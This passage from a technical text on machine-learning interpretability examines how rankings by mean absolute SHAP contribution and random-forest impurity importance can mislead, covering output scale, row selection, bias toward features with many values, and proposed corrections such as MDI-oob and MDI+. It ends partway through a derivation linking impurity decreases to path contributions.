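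Even exact contributions can rank features differently from permutation importance, which measures loss of accuracy, as the street-number example shows. A mismatch between the two rankings may therefore be a reason to examine the model more closely, but it does not prove that the contributions are wrong. Wang and colleagues nevertheless treat the permutation ranking as the truth and recommend the Tree SHAP variant that matches it better.

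### Scale, rows and summary

A ranking by mean absolute contribution can also change when the model stays the same, for instance if the output is expressed on a different scale. A model might predict loan default from two independent yes-or-no features. Half the applicants have a temporary job, and a tenth have been bankrupt before. The log-odds of default start at −1.5 and rise by 3 for a temporary job and by 10 for an earlier bankruptcy.

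| Output explained | Earlier bankruptcy | Temporary job |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Probability (percentage points) | 9 | 29 |

Bankruptcy ranks first for the log-odds but second for the probability. For someone with a temporary job, bankruptcy adds 10 to the log-odds but raises the probability only from 82% to almost 100%. Near 100%, increases in the log-odds hardly change the probability. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) reports this kind of change in ranking in a fitted model, after converting log-odds contributions from Tree SHAP to the probability scale.

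Changing the scale of a model's output can turn a zero contribution into a nonzero one. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, derive formulas for models with two independent, normally distributed features. For example, a probit model might use the normal distribution to convert the score 1 + x₁ + x₂ into a probability, where both features have mean 0 and their standard deviations are 2 and 1. When both features are at their means, each contributes zero to the score, but x₁ adds 13.5 percentage points to the probability and x₂ adds 4.8.

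Uncertainty about the features lowers the average probability in this example. If both features are unknown, the score could be far above or far below 1, and the average probability is 66%. If both are known to be average, the score is exactly 1 and the probability is 84%. Learning that a feature has an average value therefore raises the expected probability even though it leaves the expected score unchanged.

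Kumar and Chandran also examine the final yes-or-no decision. Feature contributions to this decision jump at the threshold, so two almost identical applicants on either side of it can receive very different explanations. They find that the sign of a contribution and the most important feature can depend on which of the three outputs is explained, and that the global rankings differ too.

The ranking also depends on which rows are averaged. In the first example, distance ranks above the roof terrace over all four flats, but over flats A and C alone the terrace ranks higher, with a mean absolute contribution of 60 euros against 50 for distance. Both rankings are correct for the flats they cover. A ranking for a whole city needs a sample that represents the city, and a ranking on training rows can also reflect overfitting.

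The number of rows needed depends on how much the absolute contributions vary. Wang and colleagues compared the top 20 features under marginal Tree SHAP with the top 20 by permutation importance. The lists shared 14 features when they averaged over 50 employees and 15 for every larger sample, from 100 employees to all 1,470. They conclude that 100 rows were enough. However, a constant overlap does not show that the Tree SHAP ranking had settled, or even that the lists shared the same 15 features each time. Comparing the rankings from several separate samples of 100 rows would test this more directly.

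Finally, different summaries of the same contributions can give different rankings. For the four flats:

| Summary (euros) | Floor area | Distance | Roof terrace | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute | 75 | 50 | 45 | area, distance, terrace |
| Root mean square | 75 | 50 | 52 | area, terrace, distance |
| Largest absolute | 80 | 50 | 90 | terrace, area, distance |

Squaring gives more weight to large contributions, so it favours features that matter a lot to a few cases. The maximum goes further and uses only the largest contribution. It can help an auditor who wants to know whether any applicant's result relied heavily on one feature, but it depends on a single estimate and can rise but never fall as the analyst explains more cases. The mean absolute contribution better describes a feature's typical effect.

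### Whether a feature with a low average is safe to discard

Analysts sometimes drop the features at the bottom of the ranking, which assumes that a feature with contributions of zero has no effect on the model. Marginal removal ensures the converse, that a feature the model doesn't use gets a contribution of zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that the analysts' assumption is false if the average covers only real cases.

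Their counterexample has two features, and the data points form a ring in the plane. On the ring, the model's output changes with feature 1 even when feature 2 stays the same, yet feature 1 has a marginal contribution of exactly zero at every point. This is possible because marginal removal also runs the model on points off the ring, where its outputs can be chosen freely. Contributions are linear in the model's outputs, so the researchers used a linear program to find suitable values. They required zero contributions on the ring and maximised the difference between two outputs with the same value of feature 2.

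A smaller example makes the cancellation easy to check. Suppose only three kinds of flat exist, in equal numbers: flats in the north without a lift, flats in the south without a lift, and flats in the centre with a lift. A model adds these amounts, in euros, to the average rent:

| Neighbourhood | No lift | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| North | +10 (exists) | −50 |
| South | −10 (exists) | +50 |
| Centre | 0 | 0 (exists) |

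For a flat in the north without a lift, knowing only the neighbourhood gives an expected amount of ⅔ × 10 + ⅓ × (−50) = −10, because a third of all flats have a lift. The neighbourhood therefore contributes −10 if it comes first. Knowing only that there is no lift gives (10 − 10 + 0)/3 = 0, so the neighbourhood contributes +10 if it comes second. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, which is zero. The same happens in the south, and in the centre every amount is zero. The lift gets all the credit, although the northern and southern flats both lack one and differ only in neighbourhood.

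#### The extended distribution

The remedy is to look at contributions beyond the real cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define an extended distribution, in which each feature keeps its own distribution but is independent of the others. In the example, it contains all six combinations of neighbourhood and lift. By their first theorem, a feature's contribution is zero for every combination in the extended distribution if and only if the model's output does not depend on that feature anywhere in that distribution. The real cases are among these combinations, so a feature whose contribution is always zero can be safely discarded for them too.

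The proof is short for two features. Let r(x₁) be the expected output when only feature 1 is known, c(x₂) the expected output when only feature 2 is known, and m the average prediction. A zero contribution for feature 1 means that

f(x₁, x₂) + r(x₁) = c(x₂) + m.

If the equation holds for every combination, averaging both sides over x₂ gives 2r(x₁) on the left and a constant on the right. So r(x₁) is constant, and f(x₁, x₂) = c(x₂) + m − r depends only on x₂. In the lift example, the equation holds for the three real kinds of flat but fails for northern and southern flats with a lift, so this averaging step does not apply.

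In practice, contributions are seldom exactly zero. A second theorem covers models with d features and outputs between 0 and 1. It assumes that the explained rows and the background are both drawn from the extended distribution. If a feature's mean absolute contribution is at most ε, then there is a function that ignores the feature and whose mean squared difference from the model is less than d²ε.

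This bound is weak unless ε is very small. With ten features, d²ε reaches 0.25 when ε is 0.0025. A constant prediction of 0.5 already meets that limit for any model with outputs between 0 and 1, so the bound is of no use when ε is larger. To guarantee a root-mean-square difference below 0.05, ε can be at most 0.000025.

#### The result for Kernel SHAP

The third theorem applies to Kernel SHAP's estimates rather than to exact contributions. The bound becomes d²(ε + η), where ε is now the mean absolute Kernel SHAP estimate. The extra term η is the largest gap, across all features, between the sample average and the average that Kernel SHAP approaches as the sample grows.

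Bhattacharjee and colleagues stress that the theorem does not require Kernel SHAP to approximate Shapley values well. Its proof uses only the form of the regression's solution, a weighted sum of the values v(S). But by Covert and Lee's earlier consistency result, the limit is the exact Shapley values, so η still depends on Kernel SHAP's accuracy. The advantage is that only the average over all rows has to be accurate, not each individual explanation.

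The theorem's version of Kernel SHAP also differs from the standard software. It evaluates each sampled coalition with one background row instead of averaging over all background rows, and it has no feature selection. An analyst who relies on the theorem should at least turn off SHAP's default feature selection.

Sampling from the extended distribution takes little work:

1. Shuffle each column of the data table separately.
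2. Run Kernel SHAP with the shuffled table as both the background data and the rows to explain.
3. Average the absolute contributions of each feature.

In the lift example, exact contributions over the extended distribution give the neighbourhood a mean absolute contribution of about 6.7 euros instead of zero, so the procedure reveals that the model uses the neighbourhood.

#### What shuffling costs

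All of those 6.7 euros come from northern and southern flats with a lift, which do not exist. In this case, including them leads to the right decision. In another model, a feature might affect only impossible combinations, and the analyst would keep it although it changes no real prediction. Shuffling also means that the ranking no longer describes how the model behaves on the cases it was built for.

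The guarantee for small but non-zero averages has a further weakness, because it is also an average over the extended distribution. When features are strongly dependent, realistic combinations may be a small part of that distribution. If they make up 1% of it and the overall mean squared difference is 0.001, the mean squared difference on the realistic combinations can be as high as 0.1.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues intend their procedure for analysts who already use mean absolute contributions to select features. They do not recommend it as a first choice, since better methods exist. Their examples from ten scientific papers suggest that researchers are cautious about selecting features this way. In most of the papers, the researchers focus on the top-ranked features, such as the top 20 of 48 medical variables in a study of ageing, and use the ranking to choose what to examine further.

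## Impurity-based importance and features with many values

A random forest's impurity-based importance ranks features by how much their splits reduced node impurity in total during training. Most forest software reports this ranking by default, so it is usually the one analysts compare with mean absolute contributions. It tends to overrate features with many different values, and contributions computed from the same forest partly have the same bias.

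### The decrease in impurity at a split

In classification, the usual measure of a node's impurity is the Gini impurity,

G = Σ p_c (1 − p_c),

where p_c is the share of the node's rows in class c. It is the chance that two rows drawn at random from the node, with replacement, belong to different classes. A node with only one class has an impurity of 0, and a node split evenly between two classes has an impurity of 0.5. In regression, the impurity is the variance of the outcomes in the node.

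Suppose a node holds ten loan applicants, five of whom defaulted. The tree splits them by existing debt. All four applicants with high debt defaulted, but only one of the six with low debt did.

- The original node has an impurity of 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.
- The high-debt node has an impurity of 0.
- The low-debt node has an impurity of 2 × 1/6 × 5/6 = 0.278.

The decrease is the original impurity minus the average impurity of the two new nodes, weighted by number of rows: 0.5 − 0.4 × 0 − 0.6 × 0.278 = 0.333.

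*A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shows that Gini impurity is also a variance. It equals the sum of the variances of 0/1 columns, one for each class. Using a single 0/1 column for default halves every decrease in the tree, so the decrease in the example becomes 0.167 and the ranking stays the same.

The impurity-based importance of feature k in one tree is

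Σ (N_t / n) × (decrease at t),

where the sum runs over all nodes t that split on feature k, N_t is the number of in-bag rows in the node, and n is the number in the whole tree. The forest's importance is the average over its trees. If the ten applicants are the whole sample, the first split has a weight of 1 and debt gets 0.333. If they were 10 of 40 in-bag rows, the same split would add only 0.083.

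The tree can also split the six low-debt applicants by customer number. The one who defaulted happens to have a customer number above 900, and the other nine applicants do not. This split removes the remaining impurity of 0.278 and has a weight of 0.6, so it adds 0.6 × 0.278 = 0.167 to the importance of customer number. The two importances add up to 0.5, the impurity the tree started with. Software often rescales them to add up to 1, which gives debt 67% and customer number 33%.

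If a tree keeps splitting until every leaf is pure, the importances of its features add up to the full impurity of the sample, whichever features it uses. This is true even if none of the features is related to the outcome.

### Why features with many values score higher

Customer numbers are unrelated to default in this example, but they differ for every applicant. The lone defaulter among the six has a one in three chance of having the lowest or highest number, in which case a single cut isolates that applicant. A feature with only two equally common values isolates the defaulter only if the other five applicants all have the opposite value, which has a probability of 1/32. If the tree can choose from ten irrelevant features, the probability that at least one isolates the defaulter is 98% when each feature has a different value for every applicant, and 27% when each has only two values.

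The algorithm keeps the best cut it finds, so a feature that offers more cuts is more likely to be chosen by chance. In *Understanding Random Forests*, Louppe (2014) attributes the defects of forest importances to three causes. Impurity estimated from few rows is inaccurate, the way binary trees choose thresholds favours some features, and strong features can mask others that could have been used for the same splits. In their survey of earlier results, Li and colleagues note that irrelevant features get exactly zero importance in an idealised case with unlimited data and splits chosen completely at random. The bias towards irrelevant features therefore comes from fitting trees to limited samples.

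Scoring on in-bag rows makes the problem worse because each cut is chosen and scored on the same rows. In the example, the cut at 900 perfectly fits the six training rows. Impurity-based importance does not check whether new low-debt applicants with numbers above 900 also default more often, as a fair test would. It also cannot penalise a useless split, because the decrease in impurity measured on the training rows is never negative.

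Suppose a node has N of the tree's n rows, the outcomes vary randomly with variance σ², and the cut is fixed in advance on an irrelevant feature. The split reduces the variance by σ²/N on average. Multiplying this by the node's weight, N/n, gives σ²/n, which does not depend on the node's size. A useless split at the bottom of the tree therefore adds as much importance on average as one at the top, and a deep tree has far more splits at the bottom. Choosing the best of many cuts raises the amount further.

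Li and colleagues prove a bound on the combined importance of all irrelevant features. For trees with a depth of at most d and at least m rows in each leaf, its expected value is at most a constant times

d × log(np) / m,

where n is the number of rows and p the number of features. If all features have a limited number of categories, log(np) shrinks to log p. The theorem assumes that irrelevant features are independent of each other and of the relevant ones, and it covers trees grown on subsamples drawn without replacement. It suggests two simple ways to reduce the bias, which are to require larger leaves and to limit the depth of the trees. In a simulation with 200 rows, raising the minimum leaf size from 1 to 50 greatly lowered the importance of the irrelevant features.

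Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues describe the same fault in terms of regression in *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (2025). They prove that a feature's importance in one tree, divided by the variance of the outcomes, is the R² (the share of the variance explained) of a prediction that uses only the splits on that feature. In the loan example, the debt split alone has an R² of 0.167/0.25 = 67%. But this is the R² on the training rows, which overstates how well almost any flexible model will predict new cases.

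### Simulations with irrelevant features

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, tested how much the number of values matters. They simulated 120 cases with a yes-or-no outcome and five features:

| Feature | Values | Possible first splits |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | continuous | up to 119 |
| X2 | 2 categories | 1 |
| X3 | 4 categories | 7 |
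| X4 | 10 categories | 511 |
| X5 | 20 categories | 524,287 |

The last column gives the number of ways to divide the values into two groups. The categories have no natural order, so any grouping is allowed, and there are 2^(k−1) − 1 ways to divide k categories.

In the first experiment, the null case, the outcome was a fair coin toss, so no feature was informative. A sound measure should rate all five features equally. On average over 1,000 simulated datasets, impurity-based importance strongly favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories. Counting how often each feature appeared in a split showed a similar but weaker bias.

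Permutation importance was close to zero on average for every feature, as it should be. However, it varied much more between datasets for the feature with 20 categories than for the others. An analyst has only one dataset, so an irrelevant feature with many categories could still rank first by chance.

Strobl and colleagues identify bootstrap sampling as a second source of bias, in addition to the choice of splits, because repeated rows can make chance patterns look stronger than they are. They propose a different kind of forest, available as cforest in the R package party, whose trees use a statistical framework that does not favour features with many possible splits. In the null case, this forest selected features equally often when each tree used 63.2% of the rows, drawn without replacement, but it was still biased when the trees used bootstrap samples.

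In the second experiment, the power case, the outcome depended only on X2, the feature with two values. Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, repeated this experiment with a 35% chance of a positive outcome for one value of X2 and a 65% chance for the other. The average impurity-based importance of X2 was the lowest of the five features and barely higher than in the null case.

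### Whether contributions escape the bias

Mean absolute contributions don't use impurity, so it might seem that they would avoid this problem. The loan example shows why they do not. Here are the contributions to the predicted probability of default, with marginal removal and the ten applicants as background data:

| Applicants | Prediction | Debt | Customer number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four with high debt | 1 | +0.55 | −0.05 |
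| Five with low debt, number up to 900 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| One with low debt, number above 900 | 1 | −0.20 | +0.70 |
| Mean absolute contribution | | 0.44 | 0.14 |

The customer number receives 24% of the total, compared with 33% under the impurity measure. The tree predicts default for the last applicant only because of the customer number, so this feature must have a large contribution in any correct explanation of the prediction.

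A forest can reduce the inflation because a feature's contribution to one prediction is an average over trees. An irrelevant split may raise the prediction in one tree and lower it in another, so these effects partly cancel before the absolute value is taken. Impurity decreases are never negative, so they cannot cancel. Loecher makes this point about path contributions, which are the changes in node average along a case's path through each tree. It also applies to Shapley contributions.

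Loecher also used Tree SHAP when repeating both of Strobl's experiments. In the null case, the mean absolute contributions were again larger for the continuous feature and those with many categories. In the power case, they separated the informative feature from the others moderately well, while impurity-based importance did not separate it at all. In *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, Loecher (2023) reran the experiments with forests of 400 trees and contributions that the paper describes as marginal. These contributions still inflated the importance of features with many values, but less than impurity did.

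#### The passenger ID on the *Titanic*

In an example with real data, Loecher predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic* from age, sex, ticket class and passenger ID, which is only a row number in the dataset. In a forest of 100 trees, the ID's impurity-based importance was sizeable, as were its absolute path contributions and Tree SHAP contributions, but its permutation importance, measured on out-of-bag rows, was not.

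The ID might have carried information, for example if the list was in a meaningful order. To check, Loecher shuffled the IDs among the passengers and fitted the forest again. The contributions barely changed, so they came from overfitting. For one passenger, the ID had the second-largest contribution to the predicted chance of survival, well above that of ticket class.

#### Fifty features

A larger simulation by Li and colleagues measures how well a ranking separates relevant features from irrelevant ones. It has 1,000 rows and 50 independent features. Feature j takes whole-number values from 0 to j, so the first feature has two possible values and the last has 51. In each repetition, only five features, all among the first ten, affect a yes-or-no outcome. Their effects are weak, and moving all five from their lowest to their highest values raises the probability of a positive outcome only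 from 27% to 73%.

The score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen relevant feature ranks above a randomly chosen irrelevant one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random ranking scores 0.5. Loecher repeated the simulation 100 times, using forests of 100 deep trees. Impurity-based importance scored 0.10, so it ranked the irrelevant feature higher in nine out of ten comparisons. Mean absolute contributions from Tree SHAP scored 0.66, and the best corrected version of the impurity measure scored 0.92.

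The score of 0.10 is partly due to the simulation's design. All the relevant features are among the ten with the fewest values, which is the hardest case for a measure that favours features with many values. If the relevant features had the most values, the same bias would improve the score. The simulation shows how badly impurity-based importance can fail, but it doesn't measure how often this happens on ordinary data.

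Li and colleagues let each split choose among ten random features instead of Loecher's three and got similar scores, 0.12 for impurity and 0.55 for SHAP. Raising the minimum leaf size from 1 to 100 increased these scores to 0.63 and 0.68, so most of SHAP's advantage over impurity disappeared when the trees were shallow.

### Whether the bias breaks a SHAP axiom

Loecher (2020) describes the non-zero contributions of irrelevant features as a violation of "missingness", one of the properties that Lundberg and Lee list for SHAP. They define missingness to mean that a feature absent from the case being explained contributes zero. Every passenger has an ID, so the condition does not apply to passenger ID. The null-player property is closer to what Loecher has in mind, but it covers only features that add nothing to any coalition.

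The passenger ID does not meet this condition either. The fitted forest splits on it, so changing it can change the prediction. In the loan example, adding the last applicant's customer number to a coalition that already contains debt raises the expected prediction from 0.1 to 1. A contribution of zero would be wrong for a feature with such an effect. The axioms apply only to the fitted model, not to whether a feature is related to the outcome in the real world.

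Loecher accepts this distinction in the conclusion of a 2023 paper. If the aim is to understand the forest, what Loecher calls a bias is a "true effect", because the forest uses features with many values more often and closer to the top of its trees. It is a mistake to read a contribution as evidence that the feature matters to survival or default. An auditor who found a large contribution from the passenger ID would learn that the forest had overfitted.

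Kernel SHAP has the same problem for the same reason. When it uses marginal removal, all coalitions and the same background rows, it gives exactly the contributions in the loan table. It does not distinguish useful splits from those that helped only by chance, and using more coalitions only brings its estimates closer to the forest's exact contributions, including those of the ID. So if Kernel SHAP and the impurity ranking both place an ID column near the top, their agreement is not evidence that the ID matters to the outcome.

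The forest causes this problem, not the explanation method. A logistic regression would give a numeric passenger ID only one coefficient, leaving much less room for overfitting, and its Kernel SHAP contributions would reflect this. Explaining out-of-bag or test rows instead of training rows only partly helps, because predictions for new rows still change with the ID, and taking the absolute value of the contributions hides whether those changes were in the right direction. In the 50-feature simulation, mean absolute contributions scored 0.56 on in-bag rows and 0.73 on out-of-bag rows.

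### When contributions find the right feature

Agarwal and colleagues found a more favourable result for contributions. Their simulation again has a two-valued feature, a continuous one and three with 4, 10 and 20 values, and only the two-valued feature affects the outcome. They ran it 50 times for each of several sample sizes between 50 and 1,000. The two-valued feature explained 10% of the variance of a numerical outcome in one version and raised the probability of a positive outcome from one third to two thirds in another.

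The paper that introduced MDI+ compared it with standard impurity-based importance, an out-of-bag version of that measure, permutation importance and Tree SHAP. Only standard impurity-based importance failed to identify the informative feature.

This result is compatible with Loecher's. The effect was about as strong as in Loecher's power case, where Tree SHAP also gave some separation. But Agarwal and colleagues report the rank of the one informative feature, and a measure can rank that feature correctly while still giving the four irrelevant features too much importance. The 50-feature simulation is harder because each relevant feature has a weaker effect and must stand out among 45 irrelevant ones.

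Another of their simulations shows that overfitting can distort feature contributions even when all features have equally many values. The simulated data have 250 rows and 100 normally distributed features. The first 50 features are correlated with each other, and six of them affect the outcome. The other 50 are independent and irrelevant. When the six relevant features explained only 10% of the variance and the correlation was high, impurity importance and Tree SHAP on average ranked the independent, irrelevant features above the six relevant ones. Permutation importance and the two corrected measures did not.

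In this simulation, the correlated features produce almost the same splits, so the forest divides those splits among them. As the correlation rises, the forest splits more often on the independent features, which gives it more opportunities to overfit to them.

#### Trees with known importances

Dunn, Mingardi and Zhuo (2021), in *Comparing interpretability and explainability for feature selection*, generated data from a small regression tree whose true importances are known. A two-valued feature accounts for 80% of the importance, two others account for 10% each, and three more are unrelated to the outcome. The experiment used boosted trees from the XGBoost library rather than a random forest. The shares below are averages over 2,000 repetitions with 5,000 rows and moderate noise:

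| Feature | True share | XGBoost's own measure | SHAP | Pruned single tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-valued feature | 80% | 92% | 53% | 79% |
| Second relevant feature | 10% | 2% | 14% | 10% |
| Third relevant feature | 10% | 3% | 14% | 11% |
| Three unrelated features together | 0% | 3% | 20% | 0% |

SHAP gave the unrelated features much more importance than XGBoost's own measure did, the opposite of the result in the forest simulations. Doubling the noise raised the unrelated features' combined share of importance to 32% under SHAP and 10% under XGBoost's own measure. A single tree gave importances very close to the true ones because the researchers pruned it, using separate validation data to choose how many splits to keep.

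Much of the gap between SHAP and the model's own measure may come from their different units. Measures based on reductions in squared error are in squared units, which makes small effects look even smaller relative to large ones. In the table, each unrelated feature has about 1% of the two-valued feature's importance under XGBoost's measure and about 13% under SHAP. The square root of 1% is 10%, so a change of units alone would produce most of the difference. Exact mean absolute contributions for the true tree would also differ from 80%, 10% and 10%. They would be about 67%, 17% and 17% if all its branches were equally likely. Reading the 20% for unrelated features as relevance is still an error, because their true share is zero in any units.

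In further experiments, Dunn and colleagues generated random classification trees that used three of seven features. XGBoost and SHAP performed about equally well whether or not the features had different numbers of values. Overfitting again gave credit to irrelevant features, even when none of them had an advantage in the number of cuts. Optimal Trees performed best in all these experiments, but the comparison between single-tree methods should be treated with caution because Optimal Trees is a product of Interpretable AI, where all three researchers worked. The result for SHAP does not depend on that comparison.

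### Correcting the impurity measure

The simplest fix, growing the trees as usual and then measuring the impurity decrease at every split on out-of-bag rows, hardly helps. Two groups of out-of-bag rows almost never have exactly the same average outcome, so a useless split still produces a positive decrease, again of about σ²/N on average. In Li and colleagues' simulation, this method scored 0.18, against 0.12 for the ordinary measure.

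Several better corrections exist:

- MDI-oob, by Li and colleagues, uses an identity that expresses impurity-based importance as an average of path contributions multiplied by outcomes, and calculates this average on out-of-bag rows. Contributions from an irrelevant feature are as likely to be right as wrong on new rows, so they tend to cancel.
- Unbiased split-improvement, by Zhengze Zhou and Giles Hooker, changes the definition of impurity. Ordinary Gini impurity is the chance that two random in-bag rows from a node differ in class. For two classes, the new version is the chance that one in-bag row and one out-of-bag row differ. An accidental pattern among the in-bag rows does not reduce this chance on average.
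- Loecher's variance correction multiplies each node's out-of-bag impurity by N/(N − 1), the usual adjustment for estimating a variance from a sample. This removes the average gain of σ²/N from useless splits and raised the score of the naive method from 0.28 to 0.66 in Loecher's simulation.
- Actual impurity reduction, by Stefano Nembrini and colleagues, compares each feature with a shuffled copy of itself. The copy has the same number of values but no connection with the outcome, so its importance estimates the bias, which the method subtracts. The R package ranger can do this while it grows the forest, with almost no extra computation.

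The scores for the 50-feature classification task with deep trees are:

| Measure | Li and colleagues | Loecher |
|---|---|---|
| Impurity-based importance | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Permutation importance | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Mean absolute SHAP contribution | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Actual impurity reduction | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Unbiased split-improvement | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| MDI-oob | 0.76 | |
| Split-improvement with variance correction | | 0.92 |

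The measure that scored 0.92 combines two corrections, each meant to remove the bias. Split-improvement already gives an irrelevant feature an expected importance of zero. The extra factor N/(N − 1) inflates the impurity of small nodes more than that of large ones, so it pushes this expected importance below zero, and further below the more often the forest splits on the feature. In this simulation, the factor most lowers the importance of features with many values, all of which are irrelevant. Part of the measure's lead may therefore come from a bias in the opposite direction, which could understate the importance of a relevant feature with many values.

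A measure can still fail to identify the relevant features after the bias is removed. In a regression version of the simulation, the relevant features together explained only about 1% of the variance. Impurity scored 0.09, SHAP 0.33 and MDI-oob 0.52. MDI-oob no longer favoured the irrelevant features, but its ranking was hardly better than a random one.

MDI+, the measure from Agarwal and colleagues, builds on the link with regression. For each tree, it takes these steps:

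1. Turn every split into a column that records whether a row went left, went right or never reached the node. Add the original features as further columns.
2. Fit a regression to all the columns, with a penalty that keeps the coefficients small.
3. Predict each row's outcome using only the columns that belong to one feature, with the other columns set to their averages and with coefficients estimated without that row.
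4. Compare these predictions with the outcomes, using R² or another measure of accuracy.

The penalty and the left-out rows both limit overfitting. Agarwal and colleagues tested MDI+ on real feature data with simulated outcomes, where it often separated relevant from irrelevant features more than 10% better than the next-best method. To test stability, they predicted the responses of 472 cancer cell lines to 24 drugs from 5,000 genes, and repeated each analysis with 32 random splits of the data into training and test sets. MDI+ was the most stable method for 22 of the drugs, meaning that the fewest different genes appeared in its top ten across the 32 repetitions. MDI-oob and permutation importance were among the less stable methods, which the researchers attribute to measuring importance on fewer rows.

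### Correcting the contributions

To correct a feature's contributions, Loecher (2023) calculates one set from trees that used a row in training (in-bag) and another from trees that did not (out-of-bag). The method then fits a straight line through the origin that predicts the out-of-bag contributions from the in-bag ones, and multiplies the in-bag contributions by the line's slope. In the five-feature simulation, the contributions of the irrelevant features shrink towards zero, while those of X2 hardly change.

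The shrunken contributions scored 0.89 on the 50-feature task, up from 0.66. The method also works without out-of-bag rows, because an analyst can fit two models to separate parts of the data and explain the same rows with both. It could therefore be used with Kernel SHAP and any kind of model, with about twice the computation. Loecher did this with two forests in a simulation where only X2 affected the outcome. The contributions from the forest trained on the explained rows accounted for 91% of the variance of the other forest's contributions for X2, and at most 5% for every other feature.

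After shrinking, the contributions no longer add up to the prediction. Loecher restores the total by multiplying all of a case's contributions by a common factor. For the *Titanic* passenger whose ID had the second-largest contribution, shrinking and rescaling reduced the ID's contribution to almost nothing and left the prediction unchanged. However, the forest used the ID to make that prediction, and the rescaled contributions assign its effect to other features. Shrunken contributions are better for ranking features by their relevance to the outcome than for explaining how the forest made a single prediction.

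*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen et al., 2026) proposes a correction that needs neither a second model nor out-of-bag rows. It estimates how far each contribution could change if a few extra training rows of unknown class fell into the tree's leaves. A leaf with a single positive row predicts a probability of 1, but with one more row the prediction could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. With one more row, a leaf with 50 positives among 100 rows would still predict between 0.495 and 0.505. Each contribution therefore becomes a range, which is wide if the contribution depends on small leaves. The pessimistic ranking replaces each absolute contribution with the smallest absolute value in its range, then averages as usual.

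Zhu and colleagues allowed two extra rows and marginal removal. In the five-feature simulation, the pessimistic ranking gave less importance to the irrelevant features with many values. The gain on the 50-feature task was small:

| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary SHAP | 0.82 |
| Pessimistic SHAP | 0.83 |
| Shrunken SHAP, separate parts of the data | 0.79 |
| Shrunken SHAP, in-bag and out-of-bag rows | 0.85 |

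These are averages of only five repetitions, so a difference of 0.01 means little. Ordinary SHAP also did much better here than in Loecher's simulation, so there was less to correct. Leaf size may explain this, because Zhu and colleagues' general procedure uses a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 rows per leaf, whereas Loecher's trees could have leaves with a single row. Zhu and colleagues do not claim that their method removes all of the bias. A narrow range means that a contribution would change little if the leaves held a few more rows, but it does not show whether the feature helps to predict new cases.

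## Why the two rankings agree or differ

Analysts often find that a forest's impurity-based ranking resembles its ranking by mean absolute contribution, although the impurity ranking uses the outcomes in the training data and the other uses only the model's predictions. A short argument explains the resemblance:

1. In a forest, Shapley contributions are close to path contributions, the changes in node average along a case's path through each tree.
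2. A feature's impurity-based importance is the covariance between its path contributions and the outcome.
3. Features with a larger covariance also have larger absolute contributions.

The covariance relation is a mathematical identity, and experiments support the claim that the two kinds of contribution are close. But a feature with a larger covariance does not always have larger absolute contributions, and even in small examples the two rankings can be reversed or fail to match.

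### Path contributions and Shapley contributions

In the loan example, half of the ten applicants defaulted, so the average at the top of the tree is 0.5. The average among the six applicants with low debt is 1/6, and the one applicant among them with a customer number above 900 ends in a leaf that predicts 1. For this applicant, the path contribution of debt is 1/6 − 1/2 = −0.33, and that of customer number is 1 − 1/6 = +0.83. The Shapley contributions, −0.20 and +0.70, have the same signs and the same total.

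Lundberg and colleagues explain the difference by the order in which features become known. Path contributions use only the order of the tests on the case's path, while Shapley values average over all orders. This matters when features interact. Suppose a tree predicts 80 for patients with all three of a set of symptoms and 0 for everyone else, and each symptom occurs independently in half of all patients. For a patient with all three, the node average rises from 10 to 20, then to 40, then to 80. The path contributions are therefore 10, 20 and 40, which gives the most credit to the symptom tested last, even though the effect needs all three. Each symptom's Shapley value is 23.3.

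A forest reduces this problem because its trees test the features in different orders. According to Lundberg and colleagues, path contributions for yes-or-no features converge to Shapley contributions in an infinite collection of random, fully grown trees. No real forest meets these conditions, but in their tests on kidney-disease data, path contributions approximated Shapley contributions more closely as the number of trees increased.

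Loecher and Qi (2021), in *Data-driven advice for interpreting local and global model predictions in bioinformatics problems*, compared path contributions with Tree SHAP on 164 public classification datasets. They trained a random forest and an XGBoost model on each dataset, then correlated each feature's path contributions with its Tree SHAP values across the cases. The correlations were very strong for both kinds of model. A correlation means little for a feature with almost no importance, so they also plotted the results for only the features that make up 80% of a dataset's total importance, which left out about half of the features.

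A correlation for one feature cannot show whether the two methods rank features in the same order. Doubling all of a feature's contributions under one method would leave the correlation unchanged but could move the feature up that method's ranking. A second test by Loecher and Qi compares features with each other. They retrained models on thousands of random feature subsets per dataset and correlated each model's error with the total importance of its features. Path contributions and Tree SHAP gave almost identical correlations across the datasets. For a few datasets, subsets with higher total importance under both methods had higher error, which Loecher and Qi suspect is due to overfitting.

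These results are about Tree SHAP, which Loecher and Qi define with conditional expectations, as in the path-dependent variant. That variant uses the same node averages as path contributions. Kernel SHAP normally uses marginal removal, so it can be further from path contributions when features are dependent. For the large flat with at least three rooms in the earlier Tree SHAP example, the three methods give these results in euros:

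| Method | Size | Rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Path contributions | 230 | 40 |
| Path-dependent Tree SHAP | 240 | 30 |
| Marginal removal | 210 | 60 |

### Impurity-based importance as a covariance

Li and colleagues proved the identity that connects path contributions with impurity. It follows from the definition of variance in a few lines. Suppose a node has N in-bag rows with an average outcome of μ. A split sends N_L rows to the left, where the average is μ_L, and N_R rows to the right, where it is μ_R. The sum of squared deviations in any node is Σy² − Nμ². The Σy² terms before and after the split cancel, which leaves

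N × decrease = N_L μ_L² + N_R μ_R² − N μ².

The product N_L μ_L is the sum of the outcomes on the left, so N_L μ_L² is the sum of μ_L × y over those rows. Rewriting the other two terms in the same way gives

N × decrease = Σ (μ_child − μ) × y,

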